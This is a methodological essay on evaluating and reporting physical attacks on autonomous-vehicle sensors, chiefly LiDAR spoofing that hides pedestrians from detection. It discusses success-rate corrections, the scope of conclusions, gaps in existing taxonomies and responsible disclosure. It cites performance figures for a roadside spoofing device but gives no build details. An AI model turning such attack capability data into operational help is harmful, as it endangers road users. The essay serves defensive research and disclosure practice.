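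A reviewer can use the failure rate without an attack to correct a success rate. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a share b of scans normally and a share a under attack, the attack prevented roughly

(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the detections that would otherwise have happened. In the road test at 60 kilometres per hour, the attack on the fingerprinted LiDAR had a success rate of 87% at 30 to 40 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian 47% of the time anyway. The corrected figure is about 75%. At 20 to 30 metres it is about zero, although the published success rate is 50%.

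Single-frame results also don't show how an attack's failures are spread over time. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it works in fewer than 90% of frames. Even at 90%, the car can detect the pedestrian in about five scans during an approach of 54. Five consecutive scans would give the car half a second of good data, but five isolated ones might not be enough for its tracker. A paper should therefore report the longest run of correct detections during the attack.

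The check on physical signals matters because, as Carlini and colleagues note, research often implicitly assumes that an attacker can edit a model's input directly. Replaying recordings of a real attack is an easy way to test this assumption. When Cao and colleagues fed recordings of indoor LiDAR spoofing into Baidu's Apollo software, no false obstacle appeared. If they had drawn a complete car into the data by hand, they might have concluded that the attack worked.

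Some checks from machine learning need adjusting for physical attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to verify that an attack succeeds more often as its budget grows, and to extend the graph until it always succeeds. For a physical attack, the equivalent is to vary the distance or power until the attack stops working. But a shorter distance does not always help the attacker; in the road test, success fell as the car approached. An unexpected trend therefore needs an explanation, but it may not be a mistake.

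Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their checklist blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all. The same caution applies to reviewing threat-model statements, since a study of one sensor model is sound if its conclusion is about that model.

### Wording the conclusion

A conclusion should cover only the conditions that the researchers tested.

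| Test | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers delete points from recorded data | The detector misses a pedestrian when these points are absent | An attacker can remove the points |
| Stationary LiDAR, 2 metres away, indoors | The device removes points from this LiDAR at 2 metres | The device works on traffic |
| Human-driven car at 60 km/h | The device hides a pedestrian from this LiDAR and detector at that speed | A self-driving car would hit the pedestrian |
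| Self-driving vehicle at 5 km/h | Under attack, this vehicle hits an obstacle at that speed | It would also do so at 60 km/h |
| Simulated defence against one attack | The defence reduces collisions from that attack in simulation | The car is secure against LiDAR spoofing |

Researchers can still argue for something in the right-hand column if they present it as an inference and name the conditions they did not test.

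The summary of the 2025 road test makes a correct result sound too general. It gives a success rate of at least 96% against a vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour, up to a braking distance of 20 metres, but that sentence does not name the LiDAR. The choice of LiDAR matters because the fingerprinted one did not give the same result at short range. A more precise version would be: "In four passes at 60 kilometres per hour with a human driver, the attack hid a pedestrian from a Livox Horizon's detection software in at least 96% of scans between 20 and 70 metres."

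Results from small samples also need care. Three collisions in 50 simulated approaches is a rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%. "The defence reduced collisions from 46 to 3 in 50 approaches" is better than "the defence prevents 93% of collisions", because it shows readers how small the test was.

Papers that attack a defence should be equally precise. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model may be important but does not break the defence. Someone who defeated the LiDAR defence above with a device attached to the car would have found a real danger, but would not have refuted the manufacturer's claim, which covers only a roadside attacker.

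### What existing guidance leaves out

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers some of the form's fields. Two of its three attacker goals, disrupting a system's availability and violating its integrity, correspond fairly well to jamming and spoofing. It also lists six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of the data a deployed model receives
- limits on control of the training labels
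- control of source code
- the ability to query the model

Most sensor attacks fall under the third, which would put a laser pointer 1 metre from a camera in the same category as a device that tracks a car from 110 metres away. None of the six covers position, range, equipment or cost.

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks only in terms of the machine-learning system. They call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker can use interfaces meant for normal use, and they report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries is realistic for an online service, but the roadside attacker in the LiDAR form gets only about 54 scans per pass and never sees the model's output.

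The taxonomy also counts LiDAR data as a type of image. This makes sense for the neural network, but a LiDAR spoofer cannot change every point the way a program can change every pixel. A short paragraph on physical attacks gives three examples, all using placed objects (printed glasses and altered road signs), so it offers no guidance on emitters.

These gaps are understandable in a document about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues say that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. Physical experiments add more assumptions, so a common form is more useful for sensors than for software alone.

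Security catalogues are less detailed. Cisco's AI security framework (2025) has one entry for sensor spoofing, which lists the signals as "audio, visual". *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* classifies attacks with codes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It gives the same code to misleading signs, false LiDAR points and sound aimed at a gyroscope. These codes help people find related attacks, but two attacks with the same code may need completely different equipment.

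Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, compare eight kinds of attack by the attacker's capability and the system's practical exposure. They suggest shared datasets, measures and test procedures as a direction for future research. Their categories are broad, with "evasion" including both printed patches and LiDAR spoofing.

The most useful additions come from two surveys. Xiao and colleagues provide scales for range, cost and size, and Zhang and colleagues provide ratings for an error's precision, continuity and distance from the vehicle. Reporting both beside the exact figures would make studies easier to compare.

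### Reporting an attack without publishing a recipe

Readers can judge a threat from the attack's range, total cost, conditions and success rate, without a parts list, circuit design or signal settings. A cost breakdown by purpose is enough to check the total. For the roadside LiDAR system, for example, "$2,300 for the device and $11,400 for instruments and a laptop" shows what the price includes without identifying any component.

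But withholding details makes results harder to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models. They report that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. This is a strong argument for publishing a defence in full, which usually reveals little about how to build an attack device.

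Researchers can publish recordings of the sensor's output under attack instead of the attack's design. Other teams could then test their defences without building a laser system. Recordings cannot show how an attacker would adapt to a new defence, so researchers may also need to share the technical details privately with manufacturers and trusted laboratories. Peer reviewers could see them in confidence.

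Sato, Suzuki and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated vehicles before publishing. They also described their hardware in detail, in the paper and on project websites. The detail helps other researchers check the work, but it also saves anyone copying the attack much of the time that makes it hard to carry out. Zhang and colleagues withheld exploit code and implementation details. A defence study that uses a published attack can cite it and has little reason to add instructions.

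Disclosure is harder to time for sensors than for software. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to release a fix, but no manufacturer can replace the LiDARs in its cars that quickly. The manufacturer may be able to update the software so that the car detects the attack and slows down. A private report should therefore include the affected models, the conditions under which the attack works and any temporary protection the researchers have tested. If a weakness affects GNSS receivers from many manufacturers, a national cybersecurity agency can help researchers reach them all before publication.
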